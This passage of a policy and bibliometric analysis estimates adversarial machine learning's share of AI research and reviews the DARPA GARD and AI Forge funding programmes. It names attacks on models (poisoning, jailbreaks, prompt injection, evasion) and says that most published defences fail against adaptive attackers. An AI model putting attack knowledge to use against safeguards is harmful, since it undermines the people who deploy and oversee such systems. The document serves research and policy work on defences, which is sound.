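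C4ISRNET gave no source for the figure, and it would have been hard to calculate from public data. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019) explains that 2019 was the first year the main federal programme for tracking computing research listed AI as a separate category. It adds that spending on AI research by the defence and intelligence agencies was not public. Matheny had previously directed IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and may have known figures that outsiders didn't. Without a stated calculation, though, nobody else can check his estimate.

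That November, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress had set up, wrote that "a very small percentage of current AI research" goes toward defending AI systems against adversaries. It gave no figure or count of papers. In an endnote, it named two government research programmes, TrojAI and GARD, as among the few exceptions, and cited C4ISRNET's article about Matheny's remark. Matheny was one of the commission's 15 members.

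The commission's wording differs from Matheny's in two ways. It refers to research in general instead of funding, so a reader could take it as a statement about the number of papers. It also mentions only defence. Taken literally, that excludes studies of new attacks, which outnumbered defence papers in Zhang's sample. VentureBeat repeated the commission's statement as fact in 2021, without adding evidence, in the same article that reported the rise to 1,100 papers a year.

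Toner and Acharya cite neither Matheny nor the commission, and they reached their figure by counting papers. Their estimate is therefore separate from Matheny's, but it doesn't confirm his, because a field's share of papers can differ greatly from its share of funding. A researcher can attack a small public image classifier on an ordinary computer, while training a large model can cost millions of dollars. A field of inexpensive studies could produce 1 percent of AI papers with far less than 1 percent of the funding.

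## Later counts of the field's share, 2024 to 2026

Adversarial machine learning accounts for about 1.8 percent of AI research, according to newer data from the Research Almanac, a collection of statistics on research topics run by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Earlier editions covered AI safety but had no separate page for adversarial machine learning. ETO added one in 2026, when it extended the data to cover 2019 to 2024 (ETO, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*).

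### Working out the share

The Almanac gives each country's number of papers on a topic and its percentage of the world total, which is enough to work out that total. ETO credits China with 8,984 papers on adversarial machine learning, or 27 percent. For AI as a whole, ETO credits China with 459,932 papers, or 25 percent. The totals are therefore

8,984 / 0.27 ≈ 33,300 papers on adversarial machine learning

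459,932 / 0.25 ≈ 1,840,000 papers on AI

and the field's share is

33,300 / 1,840,000 ≈ 1.8%

ETO rounds its percentages, so China's 27 percent could be anything from 26.5 to 27.5. Figures for other countries narrow the range of possible totals for the field. The American figures (6,064 papers, 18 percent) imply a total of at least 32,800, and the Indian ones (3,848 papers, 12 percent) imply at most 33,500. The same method puts the AI total between 1.80 and 1.88 million, so the field's share is between 1.7 and 1.9 percent however the percentages were rounded.

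ETO's separate figures for the most cited tenth of each year's papers offer another check. China's 1,084 papers and the United States' 854 in that group imply a total of about 3,340, almost exactly a tenth of 33,300.

Some papers don't record where their authors work. If ETO left these papers out of its percentages, both totals are too low, but the share would be wrong only if this information were missing more often in one group than in the other.

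The result also holds in individual countries. The table covers the eight countries for which ETO gives both figures, with growth measured from 2019 to 2024.

| Country | Papers in the field | Share of the country's AI papers | Growth in the field | Growth in all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 2.0% | 105% | 119% |
| United States | 6,064 | 2.3% | −9% | 35% |
| India | 3,848 | 2.1% | 395% | 212% |
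| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 1.8% | 23% | 48% |
| South Korea | 930 | 1.9% | 64% | 87% |
| Germany | 905 | 1.4% | −13% | 43% |
| Canada | 867 | 2.0% | 42% | 43% |
| Japan | 710 | 1.2% | 12% | 14% |

All eight are above 1 percent. The three largest producers are above the world figure, so the share among the remaining papers must be below it.

Counting only university research would make little difference. The ten most active companies, led by Microsoft with 140 papers, appear on at most 836 papers between them, or 2.5 percent of the field.

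### India's rise and the American decline

American researchers published fewer papers on adversarial machine learning in 2024 than in 2019, while their AI output as a whole grew by 35 percent. The field's share of American AI research therefore fell by about a third:

(1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.35) ≈ 0.67

In Germany the field's share fell even more, by about 39 percent. It fell by about 6 percent in China and rose by 59 percent in India, the only one of the eight countries where the field grew faster than AI research as a whole.

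The yearly shares can be estimated by assuming that each country's output changed by the same number of papers every year.

| Country | Estimated share in 2019 | Estimated share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| China | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| India | 1.4% | 2.3% |

On this assumption, India also overtook the United States, publishing about 1,070 papers in 2024 compared with about 960. Real output probably didn't change so evenly. American output might have peaked in the middle of the period, for instance, which would alter the estimates but not the direction of change. ETO also warns that its data for the most recent two years may be incomplete. Missing papers from 2024 would lower all the growth rates but affect the comparison between the field and AI much less.

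The American decline may partly reflect researchers changing topics. American output in AI safety, which ETO counts separately, grew by 66 percent over the same period. Researchers who once attacked image classifiers may now study how to prevent unwanted behavior in language models, in papers whose titles no longer resemble the older ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by tracking individual researchers.

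India's papers have so far had less influence. Five percent are among the field's most cited tenth, compared with 12 percent of China's, 14 percent of the United States' and 22 percent of Singapore's. ETO ranks papers against others from the same year, so the newness of India's papers doesn't by itself explain the difference.

China publishes the most papers in the field and also has a larger share of the most cited ones than the United States, 32 percent to 26 percent. Nine of the ten organisations with the most papers are Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 545. The other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The Almanac covers only papers with an English title or abstract, so it undercounts China's output.

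### How a paper gets into the Almanac's count

The accuracy of the 1.8 percent figure depends on how ETO decides that a paper is about adversarial machine learning. ETO's *Documentation* for its collection of papers describes purpose-built classifiers for AI and seven other subjects, including AI safety and cybersecurity, but none for adversarial machine learning. The count therefore most likely comes from ETO's general system for sorting papers into research fields, which ETO had expanded shortly before adding the new page.

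Gelles and Dunham (2024), in *Multi-Label Field Classification for Scientific Documents using Expert and Crowd-sourced Knowledge*, describe how that system works:

1. For each field, the program takes the text of a Wikipedia article and the titles and abstracts of papers the article cites. It turns this text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It makes a similar embedding for each paper in the collection.
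3. It scores the paper against each field by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is highest when they point in the same direction.
4. It rejects a narrow field unless the broader ones above it also score well. A paper can count as differential privacy, for example, only if computer science is among its top two disciplines and computer security among its top three fields.

A paper usually counts towards a subject if that subject is among the paper's three highest-scoring subjects, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, which calls this "a liberal standard". The rule tends to inflate totals because each paper gets three top subjects, whether or not all three fit it well. Aiken and colleagues add that top fields are not directly comparable, since two papers can share a top field without being equally relevant to it.

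This procedure does not exclude papers on generative adversarial networks, which share much of the field's vocabulary. Even if ETO has a separate topic for these networks and it scores highest for a paper, adversarial machine learning could still rank second or third. The count therefore probably includes some of these papers, but ETO does not report how many.

The share would fall below 1 percent only if more than about 45 percent of the 33,300 papers were included by mistake, since 1 percent of 1.84 million is 18,400. An error rate that high is possible. Gelles and Dunham checked their system on computational linguistics papers that people had labelled by topic. Across the 33 topics that both schemes shared, 60 percent of the labels the system assigned were right (a precision of 0.60), and it found 60 percent of the labels it should have assigned (a recall of 0.60).

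If the same rates held for adversarial machine learning, about 20,000 of the 33,300 papers would belong to the field, and these would make up 1.1 percent of AI research. They would be only 60 percent of the field's real total, which would again be 33,300 because the number of papers wrongly included would equal the number missed.

Precision may well be lower than recall for adversarial machine learning, because a large separate subject also uses the word "adversarial". But the test didn't cover security topics, and ETO has updated the system since then. Gelles and Dunham's other checks also suggest that many mistakes place papers in closely related fields. For papers from specialised conferences and journals, the expected field was among the top five in 56.4 percent of cases, and either that field or a closely related one was in 81.1 percent.

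The denominator causes a smaller problem. ETO identifies AI papers with different models, trained on arXiv's subject labels, so some papers in the numerator may not be among the 1.84 million. The denominator also includes much applied work, such as the nearly 200,000 papers that ETO classifies as AI and medicine. Excluding those would raise the field's share to about 2 percent if few of them concern attacks.

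The Almanac's total for the field is almost six times the number of relevant robustness papers in the 2022 estimate, although the total number of AI papers is similar in both counts. Growth explains only part of the difference. The newer count classifies papers individually, so it can include those scattered across other subjects. Its inclusion rule is also looser, and it leaves out papers published only in Chinese.

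### The two percent for AI safety

A similar figure, that AI safety makes up about 2 percent of AI research, comes from a different source, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. It reports about 45,000 AI safety papers from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312 percent over the period. The later Almanac data imply about 56,000 papers for 2019 to 2024, or 3 percent of AI research.

Part of that increase may come from changes in the data. ETO credited 30 percent of the 45,000 papers, about 13,500, to American organisations. The later edition has only 11,829 American papers, even though its total is larger, it covers five of the same six years, and American output was growing. ETO had changed its sources and its method of identifying organisations in October 2025, so differences between editions can reflect those revisions rather than a trend in research.

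ETO's counts of AI safety and adversarial machine learning papers overlap, but neither contains the other. China has 8,984 papers on adversarial machine learning and 6,772 on AI safety, so at least 2,212 of its adversarial machine learning papers, about a quarter, are outside the safety count. For India, at least 1,521, or 40 percent, are outside it.

One reason is that the definition of safety leaves out most research on privacy. ETO also considers a paper less likely to qualify if it relies heavily on better benchmark scores to show its value, as many papers on attacks and defences do. ETO also excludes AI designed to detect network intrusions, which may have removed some papers on fooling such detectors.

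Classification errors also contribute. Two people who labelled the same 256 papers as AI safety or not agreed on 75 percent of them. The finished classifier had a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall of 79.8 percent, so it missed about one safety paper in five.

The definition also covers subjects far from adversarial machine learning, such as explaining a model's decisions and reducing unwanted bias. Adding the two shares would count the overlap twice, and substituting one for the other would repeat the error that made the 2022 estimate unreliable. The two figures are similar largely by coincidence.

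### Papers at three leading conferences

A count published in 2026 covers only papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The researchers had a language model sort all 55,794 papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. One class was AI safety, which they defined around advanced models and misalignment. The others were truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

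It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety, of which 298 were on adversarial robustness and 286 on red teaming. Together these make up

(298 + 286) / 55,794 ≈ 1.05%

Another 199 papers concern safeguards. Including all of them would raise the share to 1.4 percent, though some may have little to do with attackers.

The first sorting step makes these figures much too low. A paper on protecting a CIFAR-10 classifier from small pixel changes, for example, can be about adversarial robustness without being about advanced models or misalignment. If the language model classifies it as reliability or general capabilities, the paper doesn't reach the second step and isn't counted among the 298.

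The early years show that the filter must miss many papers on adversarial examples. It found only nine safety papers of any kind among the 2,701 papers accepted in 2019, but the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues re-examined all came from a single conference, ICLR 2018. By November 2019, Carlini (2018), a regularly updated reading list, linked to more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples.

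The filter probably works better for recent papers, because more of them deal with language models. It found 215 safety papers from before 2024. Even if all of those were about robustness or red teaming, 369 of the 584 papers on those topics would have to date from 2024 to 2026. Their share of the 33,133 papers from those years is therefore at least 1.1 percent and at most 1.8 percent, which would require all 584 to date from then.

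Even that upper figure leaves out robustness papers that the filter rejected. Privacy is not one of the 17 subjects, so papers on membership inference probably didn't fit well in any of them. The count also excludes workshops, preprints and security conferences. The papers that Apruzzese and colleagues counted made up 5.7 percent of all papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021.

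Because of these omissions, 1.05 percent is a good lower estimate of the field's share at the three conferences. It can't represent the field's share of all AI research, because the conferences publish mainly on machine learning methods, while the Almanac also includes uses of AI in other disciplines.

### Carlini's list and its successor

Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many of the defences described earlier, kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples. The list grew from "1000+" in late 2019 to 13,697 entries in September 2025, when updates stopped, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda then took over. The group trained a classifier on the original list and now runs it on new arXiv papers every week.

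Waseda University lists 2,806 papers from September 15, 2025 to September 1, 2026, or about 244 a month. Vassilev and colleagues counted a similar number of references on arXiv from 2021 to July 2024, about 264 a month. The Waseda list includes every paper that the classifier scores at 40 percent or higher. In tests on papers held back from training, the classifier almost always ranked a paper from Carlini's list above one that wasn't on it.

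Despite its name, the new list covers much more than adversarial examples. Its August 2026 entries include papers on poisoning, model extraction, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some entries are doubtful, such as a paper on using machine learning to detect attacks on web databases, which scored 73 percent. The list is therefore a fairly good tally of adversarial machine learning on arXiv, though it includes some papers on related subjects.

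Neither list gives a share, because neither comes with a matching count of AI papers. However, the 2,806 papers were probably at least 1 percent of arXiv's AI papers, since a smaller share would mean that arXiv received more than 280,600 AI papers in under a year. ETO's whole collection, which includes arXiv and four other sources, averaged about 307,000 AI papers a year from 2019 to 2024.

Combining sources can still produce a figure below 1 percent. All 13,697 entries on Carlini's list would make up only 0.74 percent of the Almanac's 1.84 million AI papers. But this calculation compares one subject on one preprint server with AI research from everywhere, and the two sources cover different years.

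### Which count to use

The Almanac's count is the best measure of the field's share because it is the only one that both targets adversarial machine learning itself and comes with a total for AI from the same collection and years. However, it includes an unknown number of papers that don't belong, particularly those on generative adversarial networks. A reasonable estimate of the share for 2019 to 2024 is between 1 and 2 percent, probably nearer 2, because the other counts leave out large parts of the field and still come out around or above 1 percent.

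ETO could narrow this range with fairly little work. If people read a random sample of 400 of the 33,300 papers and found that 70 percent belonged, the true proportion would probably be within 4.5 percentage points of that. To estimate how many papers the system had missed, ETO would need a second sample, drawn from the AI papers the system had rejected.

| Count | Corpus | Period | Rule for inclusion | Share of AI papers |
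|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya, robustness | Research clusters mostly about AI | All years to about 2021 | Relevant papers in three clusters | 0.30% |
| ETO, adversarial machine learning | Papers with an English title or abstract | 2019–2024 | Most likely, similarity to text from Wikipedia and the papers it cites | About 1.8% |
| ETO, AI safety, earlier edition | Papers with an English title or abstract | 2018–2023 | Classifier trained on a broad definition of safety | About 2% |
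| ETO, AI safety, later edition | Papers with an English title or abstract | 2019–2024 | Classifier trained on a broad definition of safety | About 3% |
| Conference count, robustness and red teaming | Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 (NeurIPS to 2025) | Language model selects safety papers, then sorts them by subject | 1.05% |
| Carlini's list | arXiv | To September 2025 | Papers on adversarial examples | No matching AI total (13,697 papers) |
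| Waseda University's continuation | arXiv | September 2025 to September 2026 | Classifier trained on Carlini's list | No matching AI total (2,806 papers) |

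## Public funding and whether the share is too small

When CSET advised the White House on AI research in 2022, it cited the figure of less than 1 percent as a sign that AI security was neglected. The US government was already funding a programme on defences against adversarial attacks, and it opened another to universities in 2026. How much more the government should spend depends on what that money achieves, and the share of papers doesn't measure that.

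### GARD, 2019 to 2024

*Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals for a four-year programme. It described the subject as "a new field arising from very recent advances", which overlooks 15 years of work on spam filters. But it rightly criticised existing defences for being tailored to particular attacks and tested mostly on still images, often from very simple datasets.

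DARPA's GARD programme would not fund defences designed for only one attack. Teams had to work on audio or video as well as still images, and each of the three phases was to include at least one test in the physical world. Later phases combined several sensors, such as a camera and a microphone. GARD covered evasion and poisoning but not privacy attacks, so it addressed only part of the field.

DARPA also barred organisations that developed defences from working on the testbed, and a government evaluator ran the tests. This separation dealt with designers' tendency to test their own defences too gently, which had misled the field for years.

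DARPA set numerical targets using four accuracy figures. Write *N* for a model's accuracy with no attack and no defence, *P* for its accuracy under attack with no defence, *B* for its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, such as that of Mądry and colleagues, and *M* for its accuracy under attack with the new defence. The two measures were

recovery = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

improvement = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

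Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90 to 10 percent, the existing defence raises it to 30 percent, and a new one raises it to 50 percent. The new defence recovers half of the lost accuracy, twice as much as the existing one.

| Phase | Images: recovery, improvement | Sound and video: recovery, improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 months) | 0.3, 1.3 | 0.3, 1.3 |
| 2 (18 months) | 0.7, 2 | 0.7, 10 |
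| 3 (18 months) | 0.95, 3 | 0.95, 100 |

The final targets were extremely ambitious. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison of CIFAR-10 models, the most robust one scored 75.28 percent under attack and the best ordinary classifier scored 99.5 percent without one. If the attack reduces an undefended model to zero, as it usually does, the recovery is

75.28 / 99.5 ≈ 0.76

That would pass the second phase but not the third, on much simpler images than DARPA planned to use.

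The improvement targets also depended on how bad the existing defence was. A new defence can recover at most all of the lost accuracy, so it can be 100 times better only if the old one recovered 1 percent or less. That may have been realistic for sound and video, which few people had studied. On CIFAR-10, even a threefold improvement is impossible, because the method of Mądry and colleagues already recovers nearly half of the lost accuracy.

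A more serious weakness was that GARD relied on published attacks and barred its teams from developing new ones. The testbed team could adapt a published attack to a new setting, such as the physical world. But Tramèr and colleagues showed a year later that surviving attacks designed for earlier defences is only a basic check. A GARD defence could therefore have met its target and still failed against the first attack designed for it.

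### What GARD produced

The clearest results are free tools. DARPA's *GARD* credits them to researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google. Armory is a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in a chosen scenario and lets other researchers repeat the test. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that also covers model extraction and membership inference. APRICOT is a set of images for testing whether printed patches fool object detectors in real scenes. Google contributed "test dummies", which are sample defences for researchers to practise on, each representing a common approach.

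Researchers needed these tools, since Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing them. According to DARPA (2021), the toolbox began outside the GARD programme as a way for academics to share code, and GARD paid to improve it.

There is much less evidence on the defences themselves. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of its tools, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Neither that article nor DARPA's page on the programme gives scores showing how close any team came to the 2019 targets.

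DARPA did not fix the size of individual awards in advance. Intel, which led a team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described their share as a "multimillion-dollar" effort. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. DARPA had invested more than $2 billion since 2018 in AI Next, its wider AI campaign, or very roughly $350 million a year. GARD's last request was about 3 percent of that annual figure. This is well above the 1 percent of AI funding that Matheny mentioned in 2019, but a military agency has an unusual interest in opponents, so its budget is weak evidence about AI funding in general.

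GARD also didn't produce a visible rise in American output. The Almanac shows that American papers in the field fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2024, almost exactly the years of the programme. They might have fallen further without it, and a few teams could hardly have changed a total of 6,064 papers by much. Still, the decline suggests that a programme of this size won't change the field's share.

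### AI Forge

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control (methods that keep a system within its operators' intentions). DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, developed AI Forge with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, sets out 15 research challenges that draw on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

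Five of the challenges concern adversarial robustness:

- training models that withstand poisoned data when nobody can check the whole dataset
- defending systems against attackers, including other AI systems, that probe them repeatedly and adapt
- keeping a group of AI agents working when an attacker controls some of them
- protecting systems that go on learning from new data after release
- designing tests that are credible enough to support decisions about deployment.

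The fourth is a modern form of the problem that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006. The guide's position is that the military benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, so the research is meant to make them safer, not to determine whether they should be used.

AI Forge improves on GARD because the guide calls for researchers to test defences explicitly against adaptive attackers and to use common measures of performance under such attacks. It also calls on poisoning researchers to state their threat models, including the stage of training at which the attacker intervenes.

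The grants are fairly small and short. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year. It envisages several awards annually. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the company that operates the programme's website, gives a cap of $1.5 million for the first round, with computing budgeted separately. In August 2026 it listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. New rounds are due about every six months.

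If DARPA made ten awards a year at the first-round cap and a third of them went to adversarial robustness, the field would receive about $5 million a year, half of GARD's last annual request, though the real figure could be quite different. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, on a single challenge, so robustness researchers first have to compete with colleagues in interpretability and control for their university's slot.

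The one-year limit suits the challenge on testing better than the one on poisoning, because it may take years to find out whether a defence against poisoning works. But recipients have to share their results, preferably as open-source software, so other researchers can attack a defence soon after its release.

Britain has also used public money to pay for attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute was the main sponsor of the Gray Swan contest on AI agents, whose prize pool was little more than a tenth of the AI Forge cap. Sponsors pay prizes only for attempts that succeed. But contests suit attacks better than defences, because judges can recognise a successful attack immediately, whereas they can't tell whether a defence works until people have tried to break it.

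### The case for more public money

In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) writes that companies will fix failures that directly cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad service. They are less likely to pay for costly basic research, protection against attacks by foreign states, or prevention of failures among interacting AI agents, where liability is unclear. The AI Forge guide also says its challenges are underfunded because they have no immediate commercial payoff, but it gives no spending figures.

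Suppose a new defence would cost $3 million to develop and would save each of 20 companies $500,000. The total saving would be $10 million, but no single company would pay for it, and each would rather wait for another to do so. A government can fund the defence and give it to all of them, which is a good argument for AI Forge's rules on open-source sharing.

This argument applies to basic research in almost any subject, so it doesn't show that adversarial machine learning in particular gets too little public funding. Some of the field's benefits also go to the company that pays for the research. OpenAI and Anthropic have reasons to stop jailbreaks of their own products, and both put considerable effort into it. The case for public money is stronger for shared test tools and for research on poisoned public data, which harms everyone who trains on it.

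Kraprayoon suggests that US agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance. This range isn't comparable to the field's 1 to 2 percent share of papers, because it is a share of federal funding and also covers hardware security and the study of unexpected model abilities. Kraprayoon doesn't derive the range from an estimate of what the research would return.

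Academic rewards are a less convincing reason to think the field is too small. Making a model robust usually lowers its ordinary accuracy, which looks bad on a standard leaderboard, but robustness has had its own leaderboard since 2020, and attacks on public image classifiers require few resources and are easy to publish. These rewards probably distort what the field studies more than they reduce its size, by favouring another small gain in robust accuracy over, say, a study of what an attack costs a criminal.

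Security is also harder to add late. Some protections, such as adversarial training, have to be applied during training, and a developer who discovers poisoned data afterwards may have to retrain the model from scratch. One of the problems in the AI Forge guide is how to remove the effect of bad data without a complete retraining. If research on such problems begins only after the systems are in use, their owners will have no good options for fixing them.

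Other protections work well when added later, such as Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 or the cryptographic key that the Chinese tax office could have required. The harm from delay is therefore a reason to fund work on training data early, but a much weaker reason to enlarge the whole field.

### How large other AI topics are

Most AI topics account for less than 1 percent of papers. If every paper belonged to exactly one topic, at most 99 topics could each exceed that share. Toner and Acharya's data from 2022 had 1.9 million papers in nearly 2,000 AI clusters, so the average cluster had about 950 papers, or 0.05 percent of the total. The main cluster on adversarial examples had 4,406, more than four times the average. This comparison somewhat overstates the field's relative size because it uses the field's largest cluster. The other two robustness clusters were ordinary in size.

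The Almanac's broader topics give a fairer comparison. The table shows new figures from ETO alongside the estimate for adversarial machine learning. The topics overlap, so a paper on jailbreaking a medical chatbot might appear in three rows.

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2024 | Share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (self-driving technology, multi-agent systems and related topics) | About 23,000 | 1.3% |
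| Adversarial machine learning | About 33,300 | 1.8% |
| Large language models | More than 130,000 | 7% |
| AI in medicine | Nearly 200,000 | About 10% |

Adversarial machine learning is larger than autonomy, which has attracted car makers and big technology companies for years. A field with these figures would not normally be considered tiny.

But a ranking of subjects by size can't show how much research each one needs. Medicine is one use of AI, whereas attackers may target any AI system, including medical models and self-driving cars. A more informative question is whether research on attacks is keeping pace with the systems that need protecting.

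By that standard, there is more cause for concern. Research on language models grew almost tenfold (886 percent) between 2019 and 2024. Assuming output in each country changed steadily, the eight countries with figures for adversarial machine learning published about 2,970 papers in 2019 and 4,930 in 2024, a rise of only two thirds. These totals count some papers with authors in several countries more than once, and the Almanac may classify some new work on language models under safety, but the difference is too large for these problems to explain easily.

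It still doesn't follow that research on attacks should have grown tenfold. The need for research doesn't rise in proportion to the number of systems, because a single good defence against prompt injection could protect thousands of products. But no such defence exists yet, and most of the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested in 2025 failed.

### Why more papers might not help

Counting papers gives a broken defence the same weight as a sound one, and the tenth paper on an attack the same weight as the first. It also misses most of the testing companies do before releasing a model.

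Doubling the field's size without changing what it studies would be a poor use of money. Much of the image research assumes attackers have white-box access, which few companies give outsiders, and few studies measure what an attack costs. Attack papers also outnumber defence papers, although more defences would help only if they withstood attacks better than earlier ones.

A government that wanted to correct this would do better to fund neglected problems than to aim for a share of all papers. Researchers could meet a target of, say, 5 percent with thousands of small variations on attacks against CIFAR-10. GARD targeted neglected problems by requiring work on sound and video, and AI Forge does the same with its challenge on groups of agents.

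### Evidence that would settle the question

The right amount of funding is the point at which another million dollars would do as much good in this field as in the best alternative. Nobody has measured that, but a simple calculation shows what would need measuring. Suppose a $1.5 million project has a 10 percent chance of producing a useful defence, and that the defence would prevent 30 percent of attacks that cost its users $50 million a year. If it holds for *t* years, the expected benefit in millions of dollars is

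0.10 × 0.30 × 50 × *t* = 1.5*t*

The project breaks even if the defence lasts one year. The benefit is half the cost if attackers defeat the defence after six months, and four times the cost if it lasts four years. These inputs are invented, except the $1.5 million, which is the AI Forge cap. The 10 percent is loosely based on a figure that Kraprayoon cites for an earlier fast-grant programme, in which more than 10 percent of projects were tied to "transformative" results. That programme was not about adversarial machine learning.

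The lifetime of defences is the easiest of these quantities to study. Researchers could draw a random sample of the defences published each year and pay an independent team to attack each one with the same time and computing budget. The closest existing sample is the nine defences from ICLR 2018, of which two had claims that held up. With so few cases, the result is consistent with a true survival rate of anywhere from about 3 to 60 percent. A sample of 100 would estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points.

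If the survival rate is rising, more money for defences would probably improve security. If it has stayed near two in nine, the money might do more good if spent on testing or on changes to the systems around the models.

AI Forge could also help measure the return on funding. Its governing council selects some proposals for a pitch day and then funds some of those, so it will know which teams narrowly missed out. Comparing them with the funded teams a few years later would show what difference the grants made, provided the council kept its rankings and somebody tested both groups' defences the same way. With only a few awards a year, the comparison would take a long time to become reliable. Choosing by lottery among proposals of similar quality would make the comparison fairer.

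The size of the losses from attacks is the hardest part to estimate, because companies seldom report attacks on their models and practitioners' own accounts are often too vague to classify. Confidential reports to an insurer or a government agency, giving the cost and method of each attack, would help set a research budget more than a more precise count of papers would.
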